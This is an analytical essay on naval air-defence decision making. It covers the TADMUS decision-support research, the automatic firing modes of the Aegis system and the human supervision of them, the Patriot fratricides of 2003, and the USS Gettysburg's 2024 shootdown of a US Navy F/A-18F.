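The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. It covered both the Stark, whose crew had failed to recognize an attack, and the Vincennes, whose crew had seen one that was not there. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains why a single altitude reading is often of little use. Crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly in between, as Flight 655 did. In that range,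 the rate and direction of altitude change are more informative than the altitude itself.

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) first measured how crews performed with existing equipment. Ten teams worked through scenarios in a simulated Aegis combat information center with six workstations. In the scenarios, set in the Persian Gulf, aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship and ignored warnings. An expert observer's notes yielded 148 errors. The most common was losing track of the overall situation (33 cases), followed by not acting on something a teammate had said (21 cases).

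In a single scenario of the study, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile one. This shows that people under pressure make the mistake easily, though it does not prove that Rogers's crew made it. According to the study, a ship can test a pilot's intentions by changing course and watching whether the aircraft follows, but only one team tried this.

The programme then built a set of displays for the captain and the tactical action officer. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish "command" displays, which tell people what to do, from "status" displays, which show them what is known. They chose mainly the second kind, because an officer deciding whether to fire needs to check the reasons. The main parts were:

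- A track history, which plotted an aircraft's past altitude and range beside the reach of its weapons and the ship's.
- A response manager, which showed the steps the orders required, when each was due and which the crew had already taken.
- A basis for assessment, which listed the evidence for and against calling a track a threat, and what an officer would have to assume to accept that judgment.
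- A priority list of tracks that needed attention.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the main experiment, in which eight teams of experienced officers each worked through four scenarios. Each team used the new displays in two scenarios and only its usual equipment in the other two, in varied order. With the new displays, the teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not at the end. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They spent less time reading sensor data aloud to each other and had fewer exchanges to clear up an aircraft's speed or altitude.

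These gains are useful, but the clearest of them would have helped the Stark more than the Vincennes. The displays made no difference to how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated with radar. The officers rated the list of evidence for and against highly as a way to avoid firing on friends and neutrals, but the experiment did not measure how often teams shot at harmless aircraft. Eight teams is also a small sample, and Morrison and colleagues could not separate the effect of one display from another.

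In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a plan for a final experiment comparing eight six-person teams that had both the displays and training with eight that had neither. The paper gives no results, and the comparison alone could not separate the effect of the displays from that of the training.

### Showing the evidence behind a label

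Fogarty and Crowe both wanted altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" beside a track. The researchers' later prototype used an arrow. Showing the direction is the cheapest improvement and probably the best, because nobody has to remember an earlier altitude, and an officer who is wrongly told that an aircraft is diving can see at once that it is climbing.

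A label should also show its source and age. The large screen displayed "F-14" the same way whether the identification came from a visual sighting or from one stray reply. A label such as "F-14: one Mode II reply, 10:20, not repeated" would have shown Rogers how weak the evidence was. Fogarty recommended making the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft, which would prevent that kind of stray reply. The system could also wait for some time after a track number changes before reusing the old number, and show anyone who types the old number the original aircraft with a notice of its new number.

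Evidence against a label should appear beside the label, where an officer will see it without asking. At 10:23 a short list could have shown that the aircraft had climbed since take-off, was inside an airway, had sent a steady Mode III code and had come from an airport where an airline flight was overdue. Rogers would then have seen how much he had to assume to call the aircraft a fighter. The list would not have proved that the aircraft was harmless, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed air routes and used the same IFF mode.

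The list of evidence has to be short. In the experiment, officers made most use of the displays they could take in at a glance, and they found the list most helpful when they had time to read it. Rogers had less than a minute once the aircraft came within weapons range. Crowe therefore also wanted an air warfare officer to confirm or reject any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. If that officer reads the altitude from the screen instead of asking the person who reported it, the check takes a second or two and can catch that person's mistake.

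## Aegis: authority to fire given in advance

Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had under four minutes to decide whether to fire. A missile flying just above the sea can leave a crew less than one minute. On ships with the Aegis system, captains can therefore make some of these decisions beforehand by approving rules for how the computer treats any track that meets set conditions. In one mode, the computer then fires without further approval, and the crew's job is to stop it if it is wrong.

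### Ninety-two seconds

The curve of the earth hides a low missile from a ship's radar until the missile is quite close. From a height of h metres, the horizon is √(2Rh) away, where R is the earth's radius. Radio waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere and so reach a little farther, and engineers allow for this by making R a third larger than it really is. That gives about 4.12√h kilometres. The missile's height extends the range in the same way as the antenna's, so the radar can first detect it at a distance of about

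d ≈ 4.12 × (√a + √m)

where d is in kilometres, and a and m are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5, the square roots are 4.47 and 2.24, and d is about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres a second it needs only 31.

Every step of the engagement, human or machine, has to fit into that time, including the flight of the ship's own missile. A trained crew can manage this by hand against one slow missile. But if the crew needed, for example, 40 seconds for each missile and could engage only one at a time, engaging three would take two minutes, and even slow missiles arrive sooner than that.

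Navies built automatic modes mainly for raids that would overwhelm human operators. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, traces the American effort to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he describes the automatic modes of Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence system as a way to cope with such raids. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire automatically under supervision, according to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015).

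By the same formula, an airliner cruising at 10,000 metres is above the horizon from about 430 kilometres away, and at 250 metres a second it needs almost half an hour to arrive. The radar may not detect it at that distance, but the crew will usually have minutes of warning. Short warning is therefore a good reason to fire automatically at low, fast targets, but a poor one for anything that climbs to an airliner's height.

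### Rules written before the voyage

A doctrine statement sets out automatic actions for "targets meeting specific conditions", according to *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text. Crews use these statements to manage the radar as well as the weapons, so many do not involve firing. The Command and Decision computer, the core of Aegis, applies the statements. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the system's radar can track more than 100 targets at once, far more than a watch team could consider one by one.

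*Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, gives the fullest public account of how crews write the rules. Scharre interviewed Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, and watched Galluch's team work in a simulator.

Preparation begins months before a ship deploys. The officers and senior enlisted sailors who run Aegis form a doctrine review board, which considers the ship's likely missions, the intelligence and the region. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may need different rules from one bound for the western Pacific. The board recommends a set of rules, called doctrine statements, and the captain decides which to approve. The crew can then activate them singly or in packages, within seconds. Some packages are for times when people can examine each threat, and others are for raids with too many threats for that. The crew also tests how the statements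 interact, since two that are harmless separately may have an unexpected effect together.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless written orders delegate this to the tactical action officer. *Battle Orders* recommends pre-planned responses for a ship that may have to go quickly from peaceful surroundings to combat.

A statement also sets how much the computer does by itself:

| Mode | What the computer does | What a person must do before a shot |
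|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target and supports the crew's calculations | Order the engagement directly |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Make the final decision to fire |
| Auto SM | Handles more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Handles the whole engagement | Nothing further, though a person can stop it |

The first three modes, including Auto SM despite its name, keep a person in the loop. Only Auto-Special places the person on the loop. The crew can apply different modes to different kinds of target at the same time. In one of Scharre's examples, one rule keeps a person in the loop for aircraft while another allows automatic fire at cruise missiles, which give less warning. This is consistent with the horizon calculation.

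Galluch told Scharre that a ship never sails with weapons doctrine active unless it expects a fight, and that he was comfortable going months without any active. He wanted automatic rules ready because the watch has only ten or twelve people, who may be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats when the missiles arrive.

### The key at red

In any mode, the crew can disable the weapons with a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch. The weapons are live when the key is at green. If it is at red or out of its socket, no voltage can reach a missile to ignite it. The switch acts on the hardware, like the launch-enable key on the Mark 41 launcher.

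The key also lets the crew test the rules safely. When a ship arrives in a new area, the crew activates its doctrine with the key at red and checks whether anything in the local traffic would have caused a shot. This works well as a test because the aircraft and radar conditions are real.

In the simulator, Galluch's team first shot down a target manually, which took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds. Even then, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until a target appeared and Galluch ordered him to turn it to green. He turned it back as soon as the missiles had launched. In the last run, the crew let the computer fire and then pressed a button to destroy the missile in flight.

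The Navy staged this for a visitor, with one target at a time, so it is weak evidence of how a tired crew behaves in a raid. It does show that the name of a mode can mislead. If the crew keeps the key at red until a target appears, a person consents to fire by turning it, and is effectively in the loop even in Auto-Special. This delays firing by the time it takes someone to notice the target and turn the key. A crew facing a large raid would presumably leave the key at green, and a person would then have to notice a wrong shot and stop it. The button that destroys a missile is little help if the target is only a few seconds away.

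Turning the key is consent only if the officer knows what will happen next. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) describes a case in which the operator of a Patriot battery on land did not know. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the battery's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radio interference. The operator moved the system from standby to ready, apparently as a preparation. But the battery was in an automatic firing mode, which the operator either had not known about or had forgotten, so making it ready caused it to fire. The missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. An Aegis officer who turns the key to green with Auto-Special active could make the same mistake, so the active rules should be displayed beside the key.

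### Judgment before the event

Defenders of automatic modes argue that a captain who writes and activates a rule has exercised judgment in advance. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for a UN expert group on autonomous weapons, supports this by distinguishing judgment from control. An operator who only presses a button to approve the computer's recommendations may control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment. But automation can carry out a judgment that somebody has already made, and it can relieve people of basic tasks so that they have time to understand the situation.

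Giving authority to fire in advance has considerable advantages. The Saratoga's officers consented to arming live missiles without judging anything, whereas a captain reviewing a rule in port has intelligence reports, experienced colleagues who can object, and as long as it takes to think. Rank and experience also matter. Galluch had served for 18 years when he took command of the Ramage, while the officer who approved the first mistaken Patriot shot of 2003 was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training. The people who wrote an Aegis ship's firing rules are also aboard, while the Patriot's rules, according to Scharre, were written years earlier by designers whose reasoning the operators might not know.

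But the captain approves only a description, so anything that fits it becomes a target, including objects nobody had thought of. The American government openly accepts this. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy in weapons, engaging specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the system. At the UN group's meeting in March 2026, several other governments pressed for binding language on human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life, and the United States again declined fixed thresholds, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

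In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a formal way to decide in advance, modelled on the advance care directive. Patients use that directive to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before sending out a system that acts too fast, or too slowly, for people to follow. The signature would count only if the commander had decided freely, had all the relevant facts and was capable of the task. To meet these conditions, the commander would rehearse with the system in simulation, where fast decisions would be slowed enough for a person to think through each one.

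Aegis crews already do much of this. They write rules with expert advice, test them and must get the captain's approval. Devitt's proposal adds a standard for that approval. By that standard, a captain who signed after receiving only part of the intelligence, or who signed a thick package of rules without working through what they would do, would not have made a responsible decision.

Devitt also gives the best reason for doubt, which is that much evidence shows advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few planning conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. Devitt hopes that machines may be easier to plan for, since people can limit what a machine does and it will not depart from the agreement. But this strict adherence can also be a weakness. A doctor who reads a directive that plainly doesn't fit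 the patient's situation can ask the family, whereas a computer applies a doctrine statement exactly as written. Patients also plan for their own bodies, while most of the danger from a captain's bad rule falls on strangers in aircraft. Devitt replies that commanders risk blame and lasting moral distress, which is true, but they have much less at stake than a patient does.

### People who watch

If the rule is wrong, the person supervising the system is supposed to catch it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that this expects too much of operators. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as computers took over more of the work, operators went from active control to passive supervision, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". The operator has little to do until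 something goes wrong, and then has seconds to work out what the computer's assessment is, what it is based on, and whether it is wrong.

Frizell and Weir (2024), engineers who design ships, reach a similar view in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*. They adapt a scale from self-driving cars to warships and advise against the level at which the automation is in control and an operator monitors it. Automation tends to fail suddenly and in the hardest situations, and the operator who must then take over has not been following events closely and is out of practice. Frizell and Weir make an exception for short tasks such as parking a car, during which a driver can stay alert. Galluch's use of Auto-Special, with the key at green for a few seconds at a time, resembles these short tasks. Leaving it on for a whole watch would be much closer to the arrangement they advise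 against.

Bode and Watts name three conditions for meaningful control at the moment of firing, besides the ability to abort. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the computer's choice. An Aegis crew that wrote its own rules should do well on the first. How well it meets the second will vary from day to day. Nobody can seriously question the computer's choice in an engagement that lasts 31 seconds from horizon to impact, so against the fastest missiles the crew may be able to exercise judgment only in advance.

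Work answers such criticism by saying that both Aegis and Patriot can revert quickly to human control. The F/A-18 case weakens this reply, because an operator who doesn't know that the system is in automatic has no reason to switch it out. A better reply is that supervision limits how often a mistake can repeat. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, but people regained control after each one. CNAS argues that if nobody had been able to halt the batteries, the misidentification behind the first shootdown could have recurred many times, since coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre compares an unsupervised weapon to an Aegis ship that its crew has turned towards the enemy coast, set to Auto-Special and abandoned. Supervision is clearly worth having, but it does less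 to prevent the first mistaken shootdown, which may be of an airliner.

Scharre's other reply is that Aegis crews are unusually careful, which he credits for nearly 30 years without another disaster like the Vincennes. That record ended in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. The psychologist John Hawley, who led the Army's study of the Patriot shootdowns, told Scharre that the Navy had spent heavily on training and that Aegis crews get constant feedback from using the system every day at sea. Hawley doubted that most military organizations would make the same effort. Patriot commanders, for instance, had to keep a certain number of crews qualified, which discouraged them from making the training hard.

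### Do people believe the computer?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. A standard example is the first mistaken Patriot shot. The computer misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and an officer accepted the identification and authorized the shot, which killed the jet's crew.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured the tendency in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. In each of ten trials, a cadet looked at a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from the wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials an adviser then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The comparison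 group was 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries who had done the same task, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials and the public in 11.6 per cent. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was not (4.6 per cent), but it made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Neither factor had much effect on the public. In the easier trials, where people could check the answer from the picture, the public followed wrong advice from the AI 9 per cent of the time.

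Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people trust computers to the right degree, though they do not claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft and so had less reason to change their answers. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, which is about what guessing would give. On a ship, skill at reading the evidence would then itself be a safeguard, because an officer who can identify an aircraft unaided depends less on the label.

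The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did something like their real job, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. This is encouraging for trained crews, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Crews may therefore stop checking a system that has been right for months.

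These experiments test people who accept or reject advice, so they apply most directly to Semi-Auto, in which nothing happens until somebody agrees. In Auto-Special, the dangerous error is failing to intervene, and a supervisor can make it without ever considering whether to intervene. The crew also has a reason to hesitate that the cadets did not, because wrongly stopping a shot could sink the ship.

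### A rule that goes out of date

A careful decision can turn into a bad one, as in this invented example. A destroyer is guarding a port in wartime. Civil flights have stopped, and the captain activates a rule in Auto-Special to fire at anything low and fast that comes from the enemy coast and does not answer IFF. The board has reviewed the rule, and the crew has run it all morning with the key at red and had no false matches. Suppose a missile meets the conditions once in ten hours on average, and a harmless aircraft once in a thousand hours. About one in every hundred automatic shots would be at a harmless aircraft. The captain judges this acceptable and has the key turned to green.

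An hour later the two governments agree to let civilians leave, and small jets start carrying them out, flying low to avoid the fighting. Twenty jets an hour cross the area covered by the rule, and one in twenty has a broken transponder. A harmless aircraft now meets the rule's conditions once an hour and a missile still meets them once in ten hours, so ten out of every eleven automatic shots would be at evacuees.

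Nothing aboard has failed. The software works, the morning's test was valid, and the captain reasoned well from the facts at the time. To prevent the first shootdown, a supervisor would have to learn of the agreement, remember that the rule covers that stretch of coast, and realize that some jets will not answer IFF, all before one of those jets appears. Once one does, the supervisor has a few seconds and the same misleading evidence as the computer. This is essentially the task that Bode and Watts describe.

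According to the 2018 American paper, even an attack on an authorized target can become "unintended" if the facts change significantly after the authorization, such as by a ceasefire. US policy requires autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else to stop or request operator input again. The natural equivalent for a doctrine statement is an expiry time, after which the captain must renew the statement. But renewal helps only if the captain has heard about the evacuation by then.

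A safer design would record the assumption behind the rule, that no civil aircraft are flying in the area, and have the computer check it continuously. Nineteen of the twenty jets answer IFF, so a civil reply would probably arrive within minutes, and the first one would show that the assumption was false. The system could then drop automatically from Auto-Special to Semi-Auto and show the crew the reason. The protection is incomplete, because there is a one in twenty chance that the first jet to appear is the one with the broken transponder. Switching to Semi-Auto would also slow the ship's defence whenever civil aircraft were nearby. Galluch's team needed less than half a minute in Semi-Auto, which leaves some margin against a single missile at 300 metres a second and almost none against one at 900.

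## USS Gettysburg and the US Navy jets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other missed the second jet by about 100 feet. The cruiser's captain decided to fire, and no published account mentions an automatic mode. His crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis in Yemen.

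The Gettysburg had much better sensors and data links than USS Vincennes in 1988, which is why The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the shootdown puzzling. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025 with many conclusions blacked out, explains much of what happened. The equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the people on watch that night did not know it had failed again.

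### An evening under attack

The Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the carrier's strike group, the ships and aircraft that operate with the carrier. The group entered the Red Sea on 14 December and launched its first strike on Houthi positions a week later. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the evening of the shootdown from the redacted investigation. Its times are in Universal Time, so the shootdown falls late on 21 December.

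Fighters took off at 16:49 to protect the ships, and the strike aircraft followed at 18:17. Four minutes later, an E-2D Hawkeye, which provides radar coverage for the whole group, reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away. It tracked eight more threats after the strike. The Houthis had responded sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders sent some of the returning strike jets to help defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and he had called his superiors about it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

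The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to an official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. By 21:51 the strike aircraft were back on the carrier, but two fighter patrols, some jets serving as refuelling tankers and the Hawkeye were still in the air. Observers aboard the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had landed.

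The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that as the remaining jets headed for the carrier, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information center, the ship's IFF had malfunctioned, and the Hawkeye's radar had a fault. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage because the cruiser's own helicopter was coming in to land. Full coverage returned only shortly before the cruiser fired its missiles, and the jets appeared on the screens as unknown contacts, which the team took for cruise missiles.

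The cruiser detected the two incoming tracks at 23:23. The captain, the tactical action officer and the officer directing anti-air warfare were involved in the decision. At 23:24 the ship announced by radio that it was engaging and fired an SM-2, a long-range surface-to-air missile. The captain considered this self-defence. About 40 seconds later the ship fired another SM-2 at the trailing jet.

The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. By the horizon formula used for the low-flying missile, a ship's radar can detect an aircraft at that height from about 120 kilometres. The jet would take 13 minutes to cover that distance, so the earth's curvature did not force the crew to decide in a minute. The reduced radar coverage and the failures of identification probably did much more to shorten the time available.

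The crew of the first jet saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone. They realized it was heading toward them only when it changed course. The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then another launch, and the pilot switched on the afterburners and turned hard. The second missile's motor burned out about five seconds before the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths from the jet.

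### Nearly five minutes without an order

The strike group's lawyer was the first member of its staff to notice that something was badly wrong. At 23:25 the lawyer saw friendly symbols on a track that the Gettysburg had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

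Other people called for a halt, but the cruiser's crew either did not hear them or did not act, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The carrier and the cruiser also gave the aircrews conflicting information. The Gettysburg tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire at it. The public accounts do not explain why, so this is not evidence that a safeguard worked.

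The cruiser's crew also did not warn the helicopter before firing. By Shukla's account, it was approaching the deck when the flash of the first launch flooded its pilots' night-vision goggles with light. The crew sent the helicopter off to one side but did not order it to leave the area, and fired the second missile while it was still nearby.

The strike group used "command by negation", which the Saratoga inquiry had recommended and in which subordinates act unless a superior objects. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. That would have been difficult with about 40 seconds between the launches. The next few minutes are much harder to excuse, because another friendly aircraft was still at risk and somebody had already reported on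 the radio that the ship was shooting at its own side.

### Equipment that had been failing for weeks

Three systems should have shown the Gettysburg's crew that the jets were American. Mode 5 is an encrypted form of IFF. Link 16 is a radio data network through which ships and aircraft share tracks and automatically report their own position and identity. Cooperative Engagement Capability combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into one picture.

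All three had known problems when the ship deployed in September, according to Shukla. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy also found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system. The problems affected identification, track sharing and weapons coordination, which all matter a great deal to the ship that runs a group's air defence.

In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer logged an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day, when there should have been none. Sometimes the display showed old IFF data, sometimes it left out Mode 5 replies, and sometimes the replies did not match the shared radar picture. On the night of the shootdown, Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. It was apparently working again when the crew fired two hours later, which may have encouraged people to trust it.

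It is less clear whether the jet itself was connected. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote early in 2025 in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16, but he relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation came out. According to Shukla's timetable, the defending fighters and the strike aircraft took off with working links, and the investigation lists the handling of these position reports among the cruiser's own deficiencies. The fault was therefore more likely aboard the ship, though the jet's link could have failed after take-off.

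The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it also mentions. Perhaps the Navy meant that the missiles did not launch by themselves.

The ship's log recorded the IFF failures. In the last five hours, the crew reset the IFF five times but did not report this to the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF on every ship. The incoming watch did not know the IFF was down. Shukla writes that the group's staff were unaware of the ship's IFF trouble, while Air Force Times reports that the group had left a series of IFF failures essentially unaddressed. The staff may have known of the general problem but not of that night's failures.

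More seriously, Eyer alleges that the Navy delivered the cruiser's main Aegis software with faults it did not disclose to the crew. He says Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from the electronic warfare operators could get stuck in the computer. An unnamed Navy officer later partly supported this account, telling The War Zone that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. But he described the problem as something the Navy discovered, so he did not confirm that anyone withheld it from the ship.

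### What an unanswered IFF query is worth

The formula for updating odds in the Vincennes case also shows why the new watch needed to know about the IFF failure. Suppose that a friendly aircraft's reply reaches the operator's screen with probability r, and that an enemy never produces a valid reply. The chance of silence is then 1 − r for a friend and 1 for an enemy, so silence multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by

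1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.99, silence multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by 100. If r is 0.5, silence doubles those odds, and if r is zero, it leaves them unchanged.

Suppose the crew initially thinks a contact is ten times more likely to be a returning jet than a missile. If they believe their equipment is 99 per cent reliable, one unanswered query will lead them to think it is ten times more likely to be a missile. If the equipment actually works only half the time, they should still think it is five times more likely to be a jet. The screen shows the same symbol in both cases. Investigators blamed the shootdown partly on "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

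An average failure rate would not have helped the crew much either, because they needed to know whether the equipment was working at the moment of the query. Eleven failures a day lasting, for example, ten minutes each would leave the system down for less than 8 per cent of the day, but an unanswered query during any of those failures would give no information.

IFF should also have served as an interlock. According to Eyer, the ship automatically challenges a target before launching a missile and cannot fire at one that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard works well when replies get through, but if a friendly aircraft's reply is lost, the interlock permits the shot because it cannot distinguish that aircraft from an enemy. The designers had a reason for this choice, since an interlock that blocked firing whenever IFF failed would disarm the ship.

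### Evidence that did not depend on the failed equipment

There were other ways to recognize the jets besides IFF and the data link. The new watch fired "despite 'multiple data points'" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). The first three rows of this table come from Eyer's early account, the fourth from Shukla and the fifth from Air Force Times.

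| Evidence | Who had it | Why it did not prevent the first shot |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Mode 5 reply from the jet | At least one operator on the Gettysburg | The radar lost the jet during the helicopter landing, and the crew labelled it a missile when it reappeared |
| Radar emissions typical of the jet | An electronic warfare operator on the Gettysburg | The operator reported it by pressing a button, and the message stuck in the computer |
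| A radio call that the jet was friendly | Someone on the carrier | The caller did not repeat it forcefully enough to get through the noise |
| The first jet's routine call before landing | The carrier's approach controllers | The Gettysburg's crew apparently did not know of it |
| Friendly symbols on the track | The strike group's lawyer | The lawyer saw them as the engagement was already under way |

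The jets' speed and height were also evidence that they were not missiles. They were flying towards the carrier at 300 knots, about half the speed of a missile just below the speed of sound, and the first was at 2,000 feet, far higher than a sea-skimming missile flies. Speed and height don't prove that an aircraft is friendly, and an officer who has just fought off drones as well as missiles might reasonably distrust a rule based on speed. But they were a reason to ask the carrier about the jets before firing.

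Each item was also easy to lose because it depended on one person getting a message through. The electronic warfare operator's report is the clearest example. In Eyer's telling, he identified the jet correctly, reported it in a normal way, and probably assumed that the officers had seen the report. If the computer had required someone to acknowledge it, he would have known within seconds that nobody had acknowledged it, and he could have shouted.

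Ships have long fired on friendly aircraft in this way. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes how gunners ashore and afloat during the Second World War mistook 144 American transport planes carrying 2,000 paratroopers for raiders and destroyed 23 of them. The gunners thought the descending parachutes were mines.

### A group that had hardly sailed together

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's summary, blames the mistake on too little training together and a lack of cohesion in the strike group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and insisting if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

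The group had planned to train together at sea for ten days before deploying, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two. One official told investigators that the crews hurried through a list of exercises and never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The cruiser then spent much of the deployment away from the group, operating with it on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

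Shukla explains that an officer on the carrier controlled the fighters while the Gettysburg controlled missile defence, so shooting safely depended on constant coordination between the two ships. The people who attended the strike rehearsal could not remember anyone from the Gettysburg's air defence team being there. The ship's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the areas where fighters and the ship's missiles might both engage. Without that plan, the watch could not easily check whether two aircraft were still due back.

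Investigators also thought fatigue and psychological strain might have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening. That seems likely after several hours of real attacks in the middle of the night, although the published extracts include no measure of it. Fatigue is a poor explanation for failures that began weeks earlier, such as leaving the IFF faults unreported.

The investigation found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not back each other up. The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman’s Deployment Citing Human Errors* describes blame "up and down" the chain of command. I think the finding about time relies a little too much on hindsight. Someone on the carrier who knew the jets were friendly had about a minute to learn that the Gettysburg's crew thought otherwise, find the right radio circuit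 and persuade a captain who believed missiles were coming. But several people were in a position to try, and one success would have prevented the shootdown.

### The verdict and the repairs

The investigators judged the captain's decision against everything he could have known, not just what his team told him, and found it wrong and "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation, and that his team could not help him correct it. But they found that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew.

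Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. Officers use "relieved" for both dismissals and ordinary handovers, and the Navy has refused to publish what punishments it gave, so the reason for his departure remains uncertain. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, partly blamed himself, writing that he had failed to assess the cumulative risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency.

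The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has begun 15 training initiatives. Hakimzadeh, the rear admiral who oversaw the investigation, advised sending the report to dozens of units. In April 2026 the admiral responsible for the Navy's combat systems said his office could now get software fixes to ships at sea faster (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). His main example was defence against drones, not IFF.

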